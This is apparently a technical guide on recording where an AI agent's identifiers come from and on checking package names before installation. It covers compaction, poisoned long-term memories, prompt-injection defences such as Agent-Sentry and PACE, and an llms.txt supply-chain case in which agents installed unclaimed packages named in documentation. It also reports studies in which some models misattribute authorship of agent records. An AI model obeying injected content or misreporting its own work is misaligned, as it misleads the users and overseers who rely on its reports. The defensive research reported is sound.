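When a session becomes too long for the model, the harness shortens it, often by having the model write a summary. Developers call this compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them about 37-fold and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the other 60%. It made nothing up, but this was a small test with direct questions. An agent in the middle of a task may well fill in a missing name from memory.

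Compaction can make a matcher wrong in either direction. If the matcher searches only the shortened context, it will tag retrieved identifiers that were cut as self-generated. Ma and colleagues describe a car rental search that returned 8,560 characters, of which the system kept the first 1,000. The correct vehicle ID came at character 2,946, and all four models that judged the call rejected it. With the full history, the three models that could handle it accepted far more of the correct values that truncation had hidden. The harness should therefore match against its saved copy of the session.

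If the matcher treats the summary as a source, it will tag invented identifiers as retrieved, as at step 5 in the table. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, describes a summary as a new text that can change what seems settled. In the record of origins, a summary counts as text the agent wrote, and the identifiers in it keep their earlier origins.

Better instructions for the summary help with only part of the problem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) includes a prompt with a section for exact identifiers, where the model must copy IDs, addresses and file names without shortening or reconstructing them. This protects the spelling, but it preserves invented names along with real ones and doesn't require the model to record where they came from. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a system that keeps the user's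 messages outside the summary, complete and in order, so an agent that loses track can still find out what the user asked for.

Long-term memory has the same weakness, and the effects last longer. Xu and colleagues had several models turn material from earlier tasks into short memories, using a prompt that asked for helpful memories and did not mention sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, 95.8 to 100% of the memories from malicious cases presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. In their remedy, the software stores the source, trust level and history of changes in fields that the model cannot edit. The words "user-confirmed" in the memory's text then have no effect, and a missing source counts as unknown. The software has to do this when it saves the memory because, as *Safety in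 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, checking the wording later cannot recover a discarded source.

An identifier's origin can also be hidden when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the request in what looks like a user message, and its answer looks like a tool result to the first. If both agents run in the same harness, they can share one record of origins. Otherwise, the first agent's harness can send the relevant entries with the message. If another company runs the second agent and sends no record, it is safest to tag that agent's identifiers "unknown" and run the same checks on them as on self-generated ones. Louck's proofs do not cover memory that several agents share.

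### SAP, Agent-Sentry and PACE

Three research systems from 2026 record in detail where tool arguments come from. Their developers designed them for purposes other than catching invented names, but a builder can reuse parts of each.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, generate example dialogues for training agents. They give every argument one of five source types.

| SAP type | Meaning | Closest origin in a real session |
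|---|---|---|
| `initial_state` | A value from the environment's starting data, which reaches the agent through the user or a lookup | Given by the user or retrieved |
| `prev_output` | A field from an earlier tool result | Retrieved |
| `self_create` | A new value that the user supplies in this turn | Given by the user |
| `prev_user_msg` | A value from an earlier user message | Given by the user |
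| `fallback` | A replacement for a planned source that turned out to be unusable | Depends on the replacement |

None of the types, including `self_create`, covers a name that the model recalled or made up. SAP doesn't need such a type because its software chooses each argument's source before filling in the value, and writes the user's messages last. A harness in a live session starts with the value and has to work out its source.

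SAP follows the rule of keeping the earliest origin by dating each value to the turn in which it first entered the dialogue, even if later calls reuse it. When it has to use a fallback, it also records the originally planned source.

Agent-Sentry is meant to stop prompt injection while the agent is running. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page or email that the agent reads. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe Agent-Sentry as building a graph of where values came from and checking whether sensitive arguments derive from untrusted sources. The original paper, *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), shows that this information comes largely from the agent. For every argument, the agent must name the source and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

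An agent can be wrong about where a value came from, so Agent-Sentry checks the agent's reports against the text of untrusted tool results. This can catch an agent that says the user supplied an account number when it came from an email. A classifier then compares the pattern of calls and sources with earlier runs. If the result is uncertain, the system checks a list of values from earlier harmless runs and, as a last resort, queries a language model. The better of two versions blocked 96.8% of attacks on the developers' own benchmark and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs.

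The agent itself has to label an invented name "generated". If it instead reports that it copied the name from a page, the list step can detect that the page doesn't contain it, but that step runs only when the classifier is uncertain. Agent-Sentry also checks only tools that change something, so an agent could open an invented web address without a check. Its list of known values omits web addresses because they change from call to call. Sequeira and colleagues tested the system against injected instructions, so its success rates don't measure how many invented names it would catch.

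*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also defends against prompt injection and comes closest to the record described above. Before a tool call runs, the harness freezes the arguments and compares each one with a map of the values it has seen. It links a matching argument to that value's history and creates a new entry for any argument without a match. When a tool writes a file, the file inherits the origin labels of everything that went into the call, and the labels carry over when the agent reads the file again.

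That rule would solve the read-back problem if invented names carried a label. PACE's labels are for secrets and outside content, and PACE does not treat a new entry as suspicious merely because it had no match. A builder who adds a "self-generated" label for such entries could use the file rule unchanged.

The harness gives each value a hidden provenance identifier, but Li and colleagues note that these "identifiers do not survive the model". The model reads and writes values as ordinary text, so the harness must compare spellings to work out whether a value the model writes is one it read earlier. This fails when the model rebuilds a string from pieces, and short values can match unrelated text by accident. PACE also cannot detect files that a tool reads without declaring them, or calls that a tool makes to other services.

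PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its component tests are more useful for designing a check, because they show what happens when a system blocks calls based only on their sources. With one Qwen model on AgentDojo tasks, this cut successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%, because much of an agent's ordinary work depends on values from outside. Li and colleagues then added a check that could release blocked calls if the user's request authorised the action. With this check, the agent completed 65.2% of the tasks and attacks still failed.

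## Whether the model can tell what it retrieved from what it made up

An agent could do without an outside record if the model could tell the names it had read from the ones it had made up. That would take three separate abilities. The model would have to tell whether a name came from its context (the text it is working from) or from memory. If the name came from memory, the model would have to tell whether it belongs to a real thing. It would then have to use this information before the tool call runs, for example by looking the name up.

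Researchers have found usable signals inside models about where a name came from and whether it is correct, but models often fail to report these signals or act on them. No known study has tested for these signals with package names, file paths or web addresses. The experiments below mostly concern people, dates, trivia and calculator calls, so their figures are only a rough guide to identifiers.

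### Telling context from memory

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations for one token, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability.

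In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to detect whether an answer came from context or memory. They needed examples with only one possible source, so they picked names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise they left the name in for the model to read. The model then completed a sentence with the name while the researchers recorded its activations.

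The better probes had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65, so differences in wording explain little of the result.

The probes did worse when the researchers placed the right answer in an unrelated passage, where nothing indicated that it was the answer. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. Text matching has the same weakness with packages named after ordinary words, because those words can appear in the context without referring to the package.

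Even a perfect probe of this kind would not solve the read-back problem, because once the agent reads an invented name back from a file, that name is in its context. The probe also does not show whether a recalled name is right, because its training examples of recall were names the model knew.

### Telling a real name from an invented one

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that models represent what they know. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler components, and found components that respond to whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Changing these components altered whether a chat model refused to answer.

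In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores each token as the model writes it. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude with web search to label the people, dates, citations and other specifics as supported or not. They trained probes on these labels. Some versions also included adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model slightly to make detection easier.

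The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The "caught" columns show the share of invented items the detector flags when it also flags 10% of the real ones.

| Method | Long answers, AUC | Long answers, caught | Trivia, AUC | Trivia, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
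| Disagreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The trivia test was relatively easy because it included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The labels for long answers contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 mistakes in correct text, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

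Suppose the best probe worked equally well on package names, and an agent produced 1,000 names from memory, of which 50 were invented. At its detection rate for long answers, the probe would catch 36 of the invented names, miss 14, and wrongly flag 95 real packages. At its rate for trivia, it would catch 47 or 48, with the same 95 false alarms. False alarms do little harm if each leads only to a registry search, but the missed names would go straight to the installer.

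A probe in one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect information about the world stored in the model reading the text, rather than a record of fabrication that only the model that wrote it would have. A team that cannot see a commercial model's activations could run an open model with a probe over its output, though this would take extra computing.

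Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tested a similar classifier on tool calls, which is closer to what a harness needs. The tools did arithmetic, loan calculations and similar tasks, and a call counted as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from a reference. The classifier's accuracy reached 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, but it caught only 53% of that model's wrong calls, compared with 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and 62% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. About two-thirds of the alarms it raised on Qwen's calls were false, and approving every Qwen call would have been right 83% of the time, against 74% for the classifier.

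Running the same request three times on GPT-OSS-20B and comparing the calls worked better, catching 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms. This method is less promising for package names because models often repeat the same invented name every time, so the answers would match despite being wrong.

Detectors that work on one kind of text may not work on another. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained also worked on medical questions and mathematics problems. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors failed to generalise even between similar question-answering tasks, apparently because they had learned cues specific to each dataset. Code may be particularly hard. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to fill gaps in code, models with 32 billion parameters got 77% of imports right,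 compared with 85 to 91% for methods, parameters and variables. The benchmark didn't test whether models could recognise their own errors, but its results suggest that a detector trained on people and dates would need a separate test on package names before use.

### Asking the model

Most users of commercial models can't read activations, but they can ask the model whether it made something up. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia. For long answers it fell to 0.58 to 0.68, well below the probes, and training the models on this question helped only slightly. The models answered yes or no, so the test does not show whether claims they made with a stated confidence of 90% would be right nine times out of ten.

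For package names, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) calculates the probability that an import is invented from registry lookups and package metadata rather than from the model's own confidence.

A related question is whether a model recognises words it didn't choose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then filled in the reply themselves with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said the word was an accident.

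The researchers then repeated the test, but inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's processing before the forced reply. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it intended the word partly by checking it against what it had been about to say.

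That check would not catch an invented package name, because the model intended to write the name, which was often its most probable output. A model could detect all the text that someone else had inserted into its output and still fail to detect what it had invented itself.

The ability is also unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers told Claude that they might insert a concept into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

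Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied longer insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its current answer or an earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its text had come from outside, it detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged its own text. With the most effective prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

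They also asked models who wrote longer records from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs that agents try to fix. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim the successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of the records, including most of its own successful attempts. Hidden formatting tags also affected the answers. So if a harness asked an agent whether it had added a particular package to `requirements.txt`, the answer might depend on whether the installation had worked.

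Models also respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. When asked directly whether a reply was theirs, the models could often tell, but they used a different internal mechanism that became active only just before the answer. Neither mechanism tests whether the text is true.

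### Making the model cite a source

A harness could require the model to name a source with each identifier it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for every sentence in its answers to questions about images. The model uses tools to read text in the image, search the web or calculate. With each sentence, it gives the supporting tool call, the relevant part of the output, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that part.

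During training, a verifier checks that the tool call happened, that the cited text is in the call's output, and that the text supports the sentence citing it. If any citation fails, the model gets no reward, even if its answer is correct.

On 2,550 test questions, with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, 77.5% of the answers had fully traceable citations after the model had learned from examples, and 93.6% did after further training with the reward. About one answer in sixteen therefore still had at least one untraceable citation, even though the system was designed and trained to cite properly.

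The kinds of false attribution come from the preparation of the training data. A model wrote 23,655 candidate answers with citations, having seen the correct answers, and the researchers rejected about 40% of them. They list the common faults without counting each kind:

- The answer cites a tool call that never took place.
- The cited text does not match the output of that tool call.
- A sentence has no evidence at all.
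- The stated relation is wrong, for example when an inference appears as a quotation.
- Removing the cited evidence changes neither the answer nor its citations, which suggests that the answer did not depend on it.

Software can catch the first three of these for identifiers, because it can search the saved tool output for the exact name. The last is harder to catch. Yu and colleagues note that a valid citation does not prove that the model used the evidence. In their example, a model cites a search result but relied on an earlier description of the image. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of agent tracing that a tool's output can also influence a decision without justifying it.

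TRACER's format also has no way to mark a claim as recalled from memory. Every sentence must cite a tool call, so a model that recalled `pdfplumber` couldn't accurately report where the name came from and might cite a search result that happened to fit. A version for identifiers would need a "from memory" option with no penalty for using it, and the harness would look up any name marked that way.

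### From signal to action

A model can detect a problem without changing what it does. In the preference experiments by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, detection and behaviour disagreed in 32 to 40% of trials. When the researchers inserted the start of the current answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion but still followed it in 28% of trials. When they inserted an earlier turn, the opposite was more common. In 28% of those trials, the model returned to its usual preference but, when asked, said that all the text was its own. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which swaps a word throughout a model's reply, also scores detection and behaviour separately, by checking whether the model remarks on the odd word and whether it still answers correctly.

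Researchers can try to use the internal signal directly. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect errors from a model's activations, but steering those activations did not correct the errors. Changing the components that Ferrando and colleagues found, however, made a model refuse more or less often. Getting a model to decline may be easier than getting it to produce the right name, which it may not know.

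Obeso and colleagues instead used software that stopped the model when a token's score crossed a threshold and substituted a reply such as "I don't know". Without the software, Llama-3.3-70B answered about 21 of every 100 questions correctly and 55 wrongly in a hard factual test. With it, the model answered about ten correctly and nine wrongly. An agent would lose fewer correct answers if a high score led to a registry search instead of a refusal.

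The most direct evidence on software names is behavioural. In the skills study by Yuan and colleagues, the models and agents invented names even though they could have returned an empty list, and most models in *Refusing the Impossible* accepted a user's nonexistent package. These tests did not examine activations, so the models may have had a signal of doubt that they didn't use, or no such signal.

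### The case for relying on the model, and the case against

Using a model's internal signals could avoid several errors that come from checking identifiers against an outside record. A probe reads the source from the model's activations instead of comparing strings, so it doesn't need a text matcher's rules for spelling, for paths that an agent joins from parts, or for names that a script builds. If a user asks for "the plumber library for PDFs" and the model writes `pdfplumber`, a matcher finds no source, even though the user described the package. A simple probe also adds almost no computing time, and its score is ready before the tool call runs.

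The model may also contain information that an existence check cannot provide. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as supported only if it was correct in its sentence, so existing was not enough. Nobody appears to have trained a similar probe on package names, but it might flag `camelot` in the PDF example, where PyPI would return the unrelated framework.

However, a model can be confidently wrong. A detector that flags unfamiliar names may well miss a mistaken name such as `huggingface-cli`, which models have probably seen many times in training. Activations also cannot show what happened after training, such as an attacker registering an invented name.

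Probes also have practical drawbacks. They need access to activations, and Brink and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, which may need retraining whenever the model changes. Looking a name up in a registry works with any model and gives current information. A high probe score is a good reason to examine a name more closely, but names with low scores are still worth looking up, since even the best detector for long answers missed more than a quarter of the invented items.

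## Deciding which identifiers to check

Every check takes time and money, and some checks stop an agent from using the right identifier. A check is worthwhile only if it prevents larger losses than it causes. Whether it does depends partly on where the identifier came from and partly on what the agent is about to do with it.

### The cost rule

Suppose an agent is about to install a package. The name is wrong with probability p. A wrong name leads to something hostile with probability q, and the user then loses L. Otherwise it usually leads to nothing, and the user loses a much smaller amount, F, which is mostly the time it takes to notice the error and try again. A check catches a share d of the hostile names and a share e of the empty ones, so on average it saves

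p[q·d·L + (1−q)·e·F]

Each check costs c. It also wrongly blocks a share f of the right names, and each false block costs B. The average cost is therefore

c + (1−p)·f·B

The check pays for itself when the first amount is larger than the second.

The rule counts a wrong name as empty if it leads to a real but harmless package, as `camelot` does in the PDF example. This simplification makes little difference for packages, since people had registered only about 1% of the invented names that Churilov looked up. It would matter a great deal for server IDs, because a wrong ID may well belong to another working server.

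### A worked example

Only p and q in this table come from measurements. The money figures and catch rates are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the name is wrong | 0.04 | Churilov's rates for models without tools |
| q | Chance that a wrong name is hostile | 1/2,282 | One of Churilov's 2,282 invented names had carried malware |
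| L | Loss from a hostile package | $50,000 | Assumption |
| F | Loss from an empty name | $0.50 | Assumption |
| f | Share of right names blocked | 0.01 | Assumption |
| B | Cost of a false block | $2 | Assumption |
| d | Share of hostile names caught | 0 for an existence check, 0.9 for an identity check | Assumption |
| e | Share of empty names caught | 1 for both | Assumption |
| c | Cost of one check | $0.01 for an existence check, $0.05 for an identity check | Assumption |

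An existence check doesn't catch hostile packages, because those packages do exist. Per name, it saves 0.04 × $0.50, or about $0.02, and costs $0.01 + 0.96 × 0.01 × $2, or about $0.03, so on these figures it isn't worth running alone.

An identity check saves 0.04 × ($19.72 + $0.50), or about $0.81, and costs about $0.07. Nearly all of the saving comes from the rare hostile package. With these values of p and q, about one in 57,000 names that an agent installs from memory would be hostile. A team whose agents install 100 such names a day would encounter a hostile one every year and a half on average, so the check can be worth running even if it catches no malware in a year.

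The result for the existence check depends heavily on the false-block rate. At the 1% rate used here, false blocks account for about two-thirds of the check's cost, but a live registry is rarely wrong about whether a public package exists. At 0.1%, the check would cost just over $0.01, which is less than it would save. The net saving would still be small, because pip already reports an error when no package has the requested name.

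### How the answer changes with L and q

The next table shows how much an identity check saves per name for different values of L and q. The cost stays at about $0.07.

| Loss from a hostile package | q = 1 in 90,000 | q = 1 in 2,282 | q = 1 in 410 | q = 1 in 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.11 | $0.41 |
| $50,000 | $0.04 | $0.81 | $4.41 | $19.74 |
| $1,000,000 | $0.42 | $15.80 | $87.82 | $394.41 |

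If q is 1 in 2,282, the check pays for itself only if L is at least about $3,100. If L is $50,000, the check pays for itself only if q is at least about 1 in 37,000.

The estimate of q is based on a single malicious package in 2,282 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 410. At the lower end, the check isn't worth doing. The current risk from these names may be lower still, because npm has replaced the malicious package with a harmless placeholder.

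The estimate of q may also be too low. Churilov did not inspect the files of 22 of the 25 registered packages, and if all 25 were hostile, q would be 1 in 91. The estimate also weights every invented name equally, although models repeat some far more than others. The 104 names that all five models invented came up about 26 times each. If an attacker registered one typical name from that group, about 1 in 245 of the invented mentions would lead to the attacker's package, and the check would save about $7 per name. An attacker who collects names from models would probably start with the most frequent ones.

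L depends on what the installed code can reach. On a test machine with no passwords, it may be close to zero. But the security company ReversingLabs found a malicious npm package among the dependencies of a cryptocurrency trading agent. The package appeared to validate data but stole passwords and keys, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets. For an agent like that, L is at least the balance of the wallets.

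The rule also relies on averages, but a company that could not survive the largest possible loss has reason to check even when the average saving is slightly less than the cost of checking.

### Checking only self-generated names

One policy is to check the names that the model produced from memory, where errors are most likely, and skip the ones it retrieved. In the worked example, an identity check saves more than it costs if more than about 1 name in 290 is wrong. Names from memory are wrong about 1 time in 25, well above that rate. If retrieved names were wrong only 1 time in 1,000, checking one would cost $0.07 and save $0.02 on average. An agent that searches before it installs would then need few checks, and its users would see few false blocks.

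The policy depends on retrieved names being nearly always right, and an August 2026 finding about llms.txt files shows where that assumption fails. An llms.txt file is a text file that describes a website's contents for AI agents. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counted 584,107 of them. A plugin had produced two-thirds of these files, so many site owners may never have read their own.

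Software companies' llms.txt files often include installation commands. 三村 (2026) reports in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* that the security researcher Alon Hertz started with a list of about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 of these files from 6,214 live domains. In the setup instructions, Hertz found at least 237 package names, domains and subdomains that anyone could have claimed. These came from 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

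The companies had published the errors in their setup instructions themselves, though attackers can also plant false instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* explains that some of the packages no longer existed or did not exist yet, and others had moved or had misspelt names. TechRadar adds that a model may have invented some of the packages while writing the documentation.

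Hertz registered some of the package names and published harmless packages that sent a signal when they ran. The first arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as the network of a Fortune 500 company. A signal from a second such company followed within the hour, and TechRadar reports a few dozen more later. Hertz has not named the companies because they are still fixing the problem, so outsiders can't confirm who they were. A signal also doesn't show whether an agent, a developer or a security scanner ran the package.

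A separate test is better evidence about agents. Hertz gave tasks to five configurations of leading models and to two command-line agents. In some runs the task mentioned only a vendor's name, and the agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unclaimed package. Without a reported success rate, the test shows that agents do this but not how often.

Hertz also found a command name that an attacker had already registered as a package on npm. Documentation from Clerk, a login services company, could lead an agent to run the command by its own name, but the command came from a Clerk package with a different name. Installing the attacker's package sent information about the user's machine to the attacker. The same confusion between a command and a package produced `huggingface-cli`. Clerk has since changed its documentation to specify the package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`,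 whose scope belongs to Clerk.

Documentation for human readers also names packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls that in July 2025 he followed the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, and got an error because nobody had published the package they named. His company, Aikido, then registered 128 unpublished package names from npx commands in official documentation. These packages received 121,000 downloads over seven months. Mirrors and scanners usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day, which would account for at most about a tenth of the total.

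In all these cases a provenance record would correctly tag the name as retrieved, and the policy would let it through. The worked example suggests that letting it through is a mistake. Hertz found one hostile name alongside 237 unclaimed references, which puts q for wrong names in documentation at roughly 1 in 238, about ten times the value for invented names. Like the estimate for invented names, this one depends on a single case. With that q, an identity check is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 2,700 of the names in such files is wrong. None of the published accounts gives the total number of names, but for the error rate to fall below that level, the files would need to contain about 75 installation targets each, on average, and few setup guides are likely to list so many.

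A narrower exemption avoids the problem. The harness can skip the check if the name comes from a record the team has already checked, such as a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a project uses. It should still check names from a web page, a skill file or a vendor's guide, even if the source is on the vendor's own domain.

### Checking every name before a risky action

A second policy is to check every name, whatever its origin, before an action that could do serious harm. This would have caught the unclaimed names in the llms.txt files as well as names that a model or a user made up. It also has the advantage of not needing a provenance record. Under the first policy, a single wrong "retrieved" tag would let an invented name through.

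The cost is modest if the harness checks only the names in the agent's commands and in the dependency files the agent edits. In the worked example, checking 1,000 names the agent generates from memory costs about $70 and saves about $810. The harness would block about 50 installations, 40 with wrong names and ten with real packages. It can also store each result so that it doesn't repeat the same check every time the agent reinstalls a project.

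Agents should not check the names of all the dependencies that packages bring in, because package maintainers, not the model, chose those names. If a harness ran this check on 300 dependencies with a 1% false-block rate, about 95% of installations would hit at least one false block, and developers would soon switch the check off.

Asking a person to approve each installation is a poor substitute for an identity check. Before npx downloads a package, it shows the name and prompts the user to confirm. Eriksen notes that nothing in this prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool, and he admits that he would have approved the missing MikroORM package if somebody had registered it. He says agents approve these prompts too. In the rule, d is close to zero for this prompt, and the prompt still takes up the user's time.

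### Containing the damage

The third policy is to let some bad names through and limit the harm they can do. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, passwords and network connections its code can reach, and the harness checks few names or none.

The best argument for this policy is that a package with the correct name can still contain hostile code. On 1 June 2026, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that the affected versions averaged about 80,000 downloads a week in total. An identity check would have passed these packages because their names and publisher were correct. If an agent had installed one in a sandbox without passwords, the code would have had little to steal.

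A sandbox can also make name checks cost more than they save. If it reduces the loss L from $50,000 to $2,000, an identity check saves about $0.05 per name but still costs $0.07. But if the sandbox fails in one case out of ten, and each failure causes the full $50,000 loss, the average loss rises to $6,800 and the check saves about $0.13. A team that relies on a sandbox alone therefore needs good evidence that it rarely fails.

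Each signal that Hertz received came from an environment that let newly installed code connect to an outside server. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the package registry would have blocked these signals, although the package would still have run.

Some harm also happens outside the sandbox. If an agent adds a hostile package to a project's dependency file, a colleague or a production server may install it later with full access. The cryptocurrency agent needed access to the wallets to do its job, so it could not be isolated from them. A sandbox also cannot stop an agent from emailing the wrong person or deleting the wrong server when its task requires it to send email or manage servers outside the sandbox.

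### Choosing a check for each action

The second and third policies work best together. A sandbox limits the damage when a correct name leads to hostile code, and identity checks cover actions that have effects outside the sandbox. The origin of a name still helps decide when to skip a check and when to require more than one.

An agent rarely needs to check a local file's path before reading it. If the file is missing, the error does almost no harm, and if it is the wrong file, the agent can usually notice and open another. A guessed web address is riskier, because the request can send private data to a stranger and the page can contain hostile instructions.

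Deletion is at the other extreme. Here q is the chance that a wrong ID belongs to something valuable, which is far higher than the chance that a wrong package name belongs to a hostile package. If an ID from the user is wrong 1 time in 1,000, half of the wrong IDs belong to a real server, and losing that server costs $10,000, then an identity check that catches 90% of these errors saves an average of $4.50 per deletion, many times its cost. An existence check would catch none of them, because the servers exist.

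The table applies this reasoning to each combination of origin and action. "Confirm" means the user sees what the identifier refers to, such as the server's name and contents, before approving the action. "Look up first" means the harness blocks the action until the agent has retrieved the identifier from a reliable source or the user has supplied it. Identifiers of unknown origin belong in the last row.

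| Origin | Read | Install | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given in full by the user | None | Identity | None | Identity |
| Retrieved from a record the team has checked | None | None, if the version is the same | None | Identity |
| Retrieved from other text, such as documentation or a skill file | None | Identity | Identity | Identity and confirm |
| Assembled from retrieved parts | None for a local file, identity for a web address | Identity | Identity and confirm | Identity and confirm |
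| Self-generated | None for a local file, identity for a web address | Identity | Look up first, then confirm | Look up first, then identity and confirm |

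## Checking packages, repositories and skills

Before an agent installs a package, the harness should answer four questions, in the order shown here.

| Question | How to answer it | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | Look it up in the registry | A wrong or hostile package with that name |
| Is it the project the user meant? | Find the package name in the project's official documentation, and compare the description and publisher with the request | Errors in the documentation, copied descriptions, stolen publisher accounts |
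| Is it old and widely used enough to trust? | Look at release dates and downloads | Attackers who wait, and old packages that do something else |
| Will the command install the exact release that passed? | Specify the version and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the file's contents | Malicious code already in that release, and dependencies with no fixed version |

Looking up a package's name checks that it exists, and comparing the package with the request checks that it is the right one. An agent needs the same four answers for repositories and skills, but it checks the owner's account instead of the publisher's.

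### Does the name exist?

For a Python package, the harness sends the name to PyPI and receives either the package's details or a "not found" error. An error is a good reason to stop the installation, but the name may still be right, because some packages are private or exist only on the developer's machine. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) looked up the 34 package names that Schipper's coding agents had proposed installing in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool that Schipper had written and never published.

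A name that exists can still belong to the wrong package. A model that needs to read tables from PDFs may suggest `pip install tabula`. PyPI has a package of that name, but it formats plain-text tables and was last released in November 2012. The PDF library is `tabula-py`. As with Camelot, the mistake comes from the module's name, because programs load `tabula-py` with `import tabula`. Schipper found that three similar names, `pil`, `faiss` and `haystack`, also exist. The `haystack` on PyPI searches a running program's memory, but most developers who use the name mean `haystack-ai`, a framework for building applications with language models.

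Schipper took these names from *Names Can Hurt* by Raj and Sahu (2026), an August 2026 study of models that people can run on their own machines. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 handwritten Python requests, about a third of them meant to provoke invented names, and passed its failures to Llama 3.3 70B. Their software extracted 823 package names from the answers and flagged 179 as invented. Of the flagged names, 90 were on PyPI, so an existence check would not have caught them.

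Some of those 90 flags were probably false alarms, because the software took names from import statements as well as install commands. `pil` accounts for 36 of the flags, but `import PIL` is the correct way to load the image library Pillow. `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also correct import names for well-known libraries. Together, the six names account for 54 of the 90 flags. Raj and Sahu did not inspect the registered packages, so the study doesn't show whether any were hostile.

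A wrong package name often belongs to a real package. Anyone who copies an import name into an install command will get the wrong package, without an error, if that name belongs to a different package. This is compatible with Churilov's finding that people had registered only about 1% of invented names, because Churilov counted only names that were initially unregistered.

### Is it the project the user meant?

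The best evidence that a package is genuine is a link to it from the project. A link from the package page to the project proves little, because publishers write their own package pages and can link to any website. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting lookalike packages, assumes that an attacker can copy a real package's description, repository link and version numbers. The harness should therefore start from the project's own website or repository, find the install command there and check that the package name matches exactly. It should also check that the description fits the request and that the publisher is the account the project uses.

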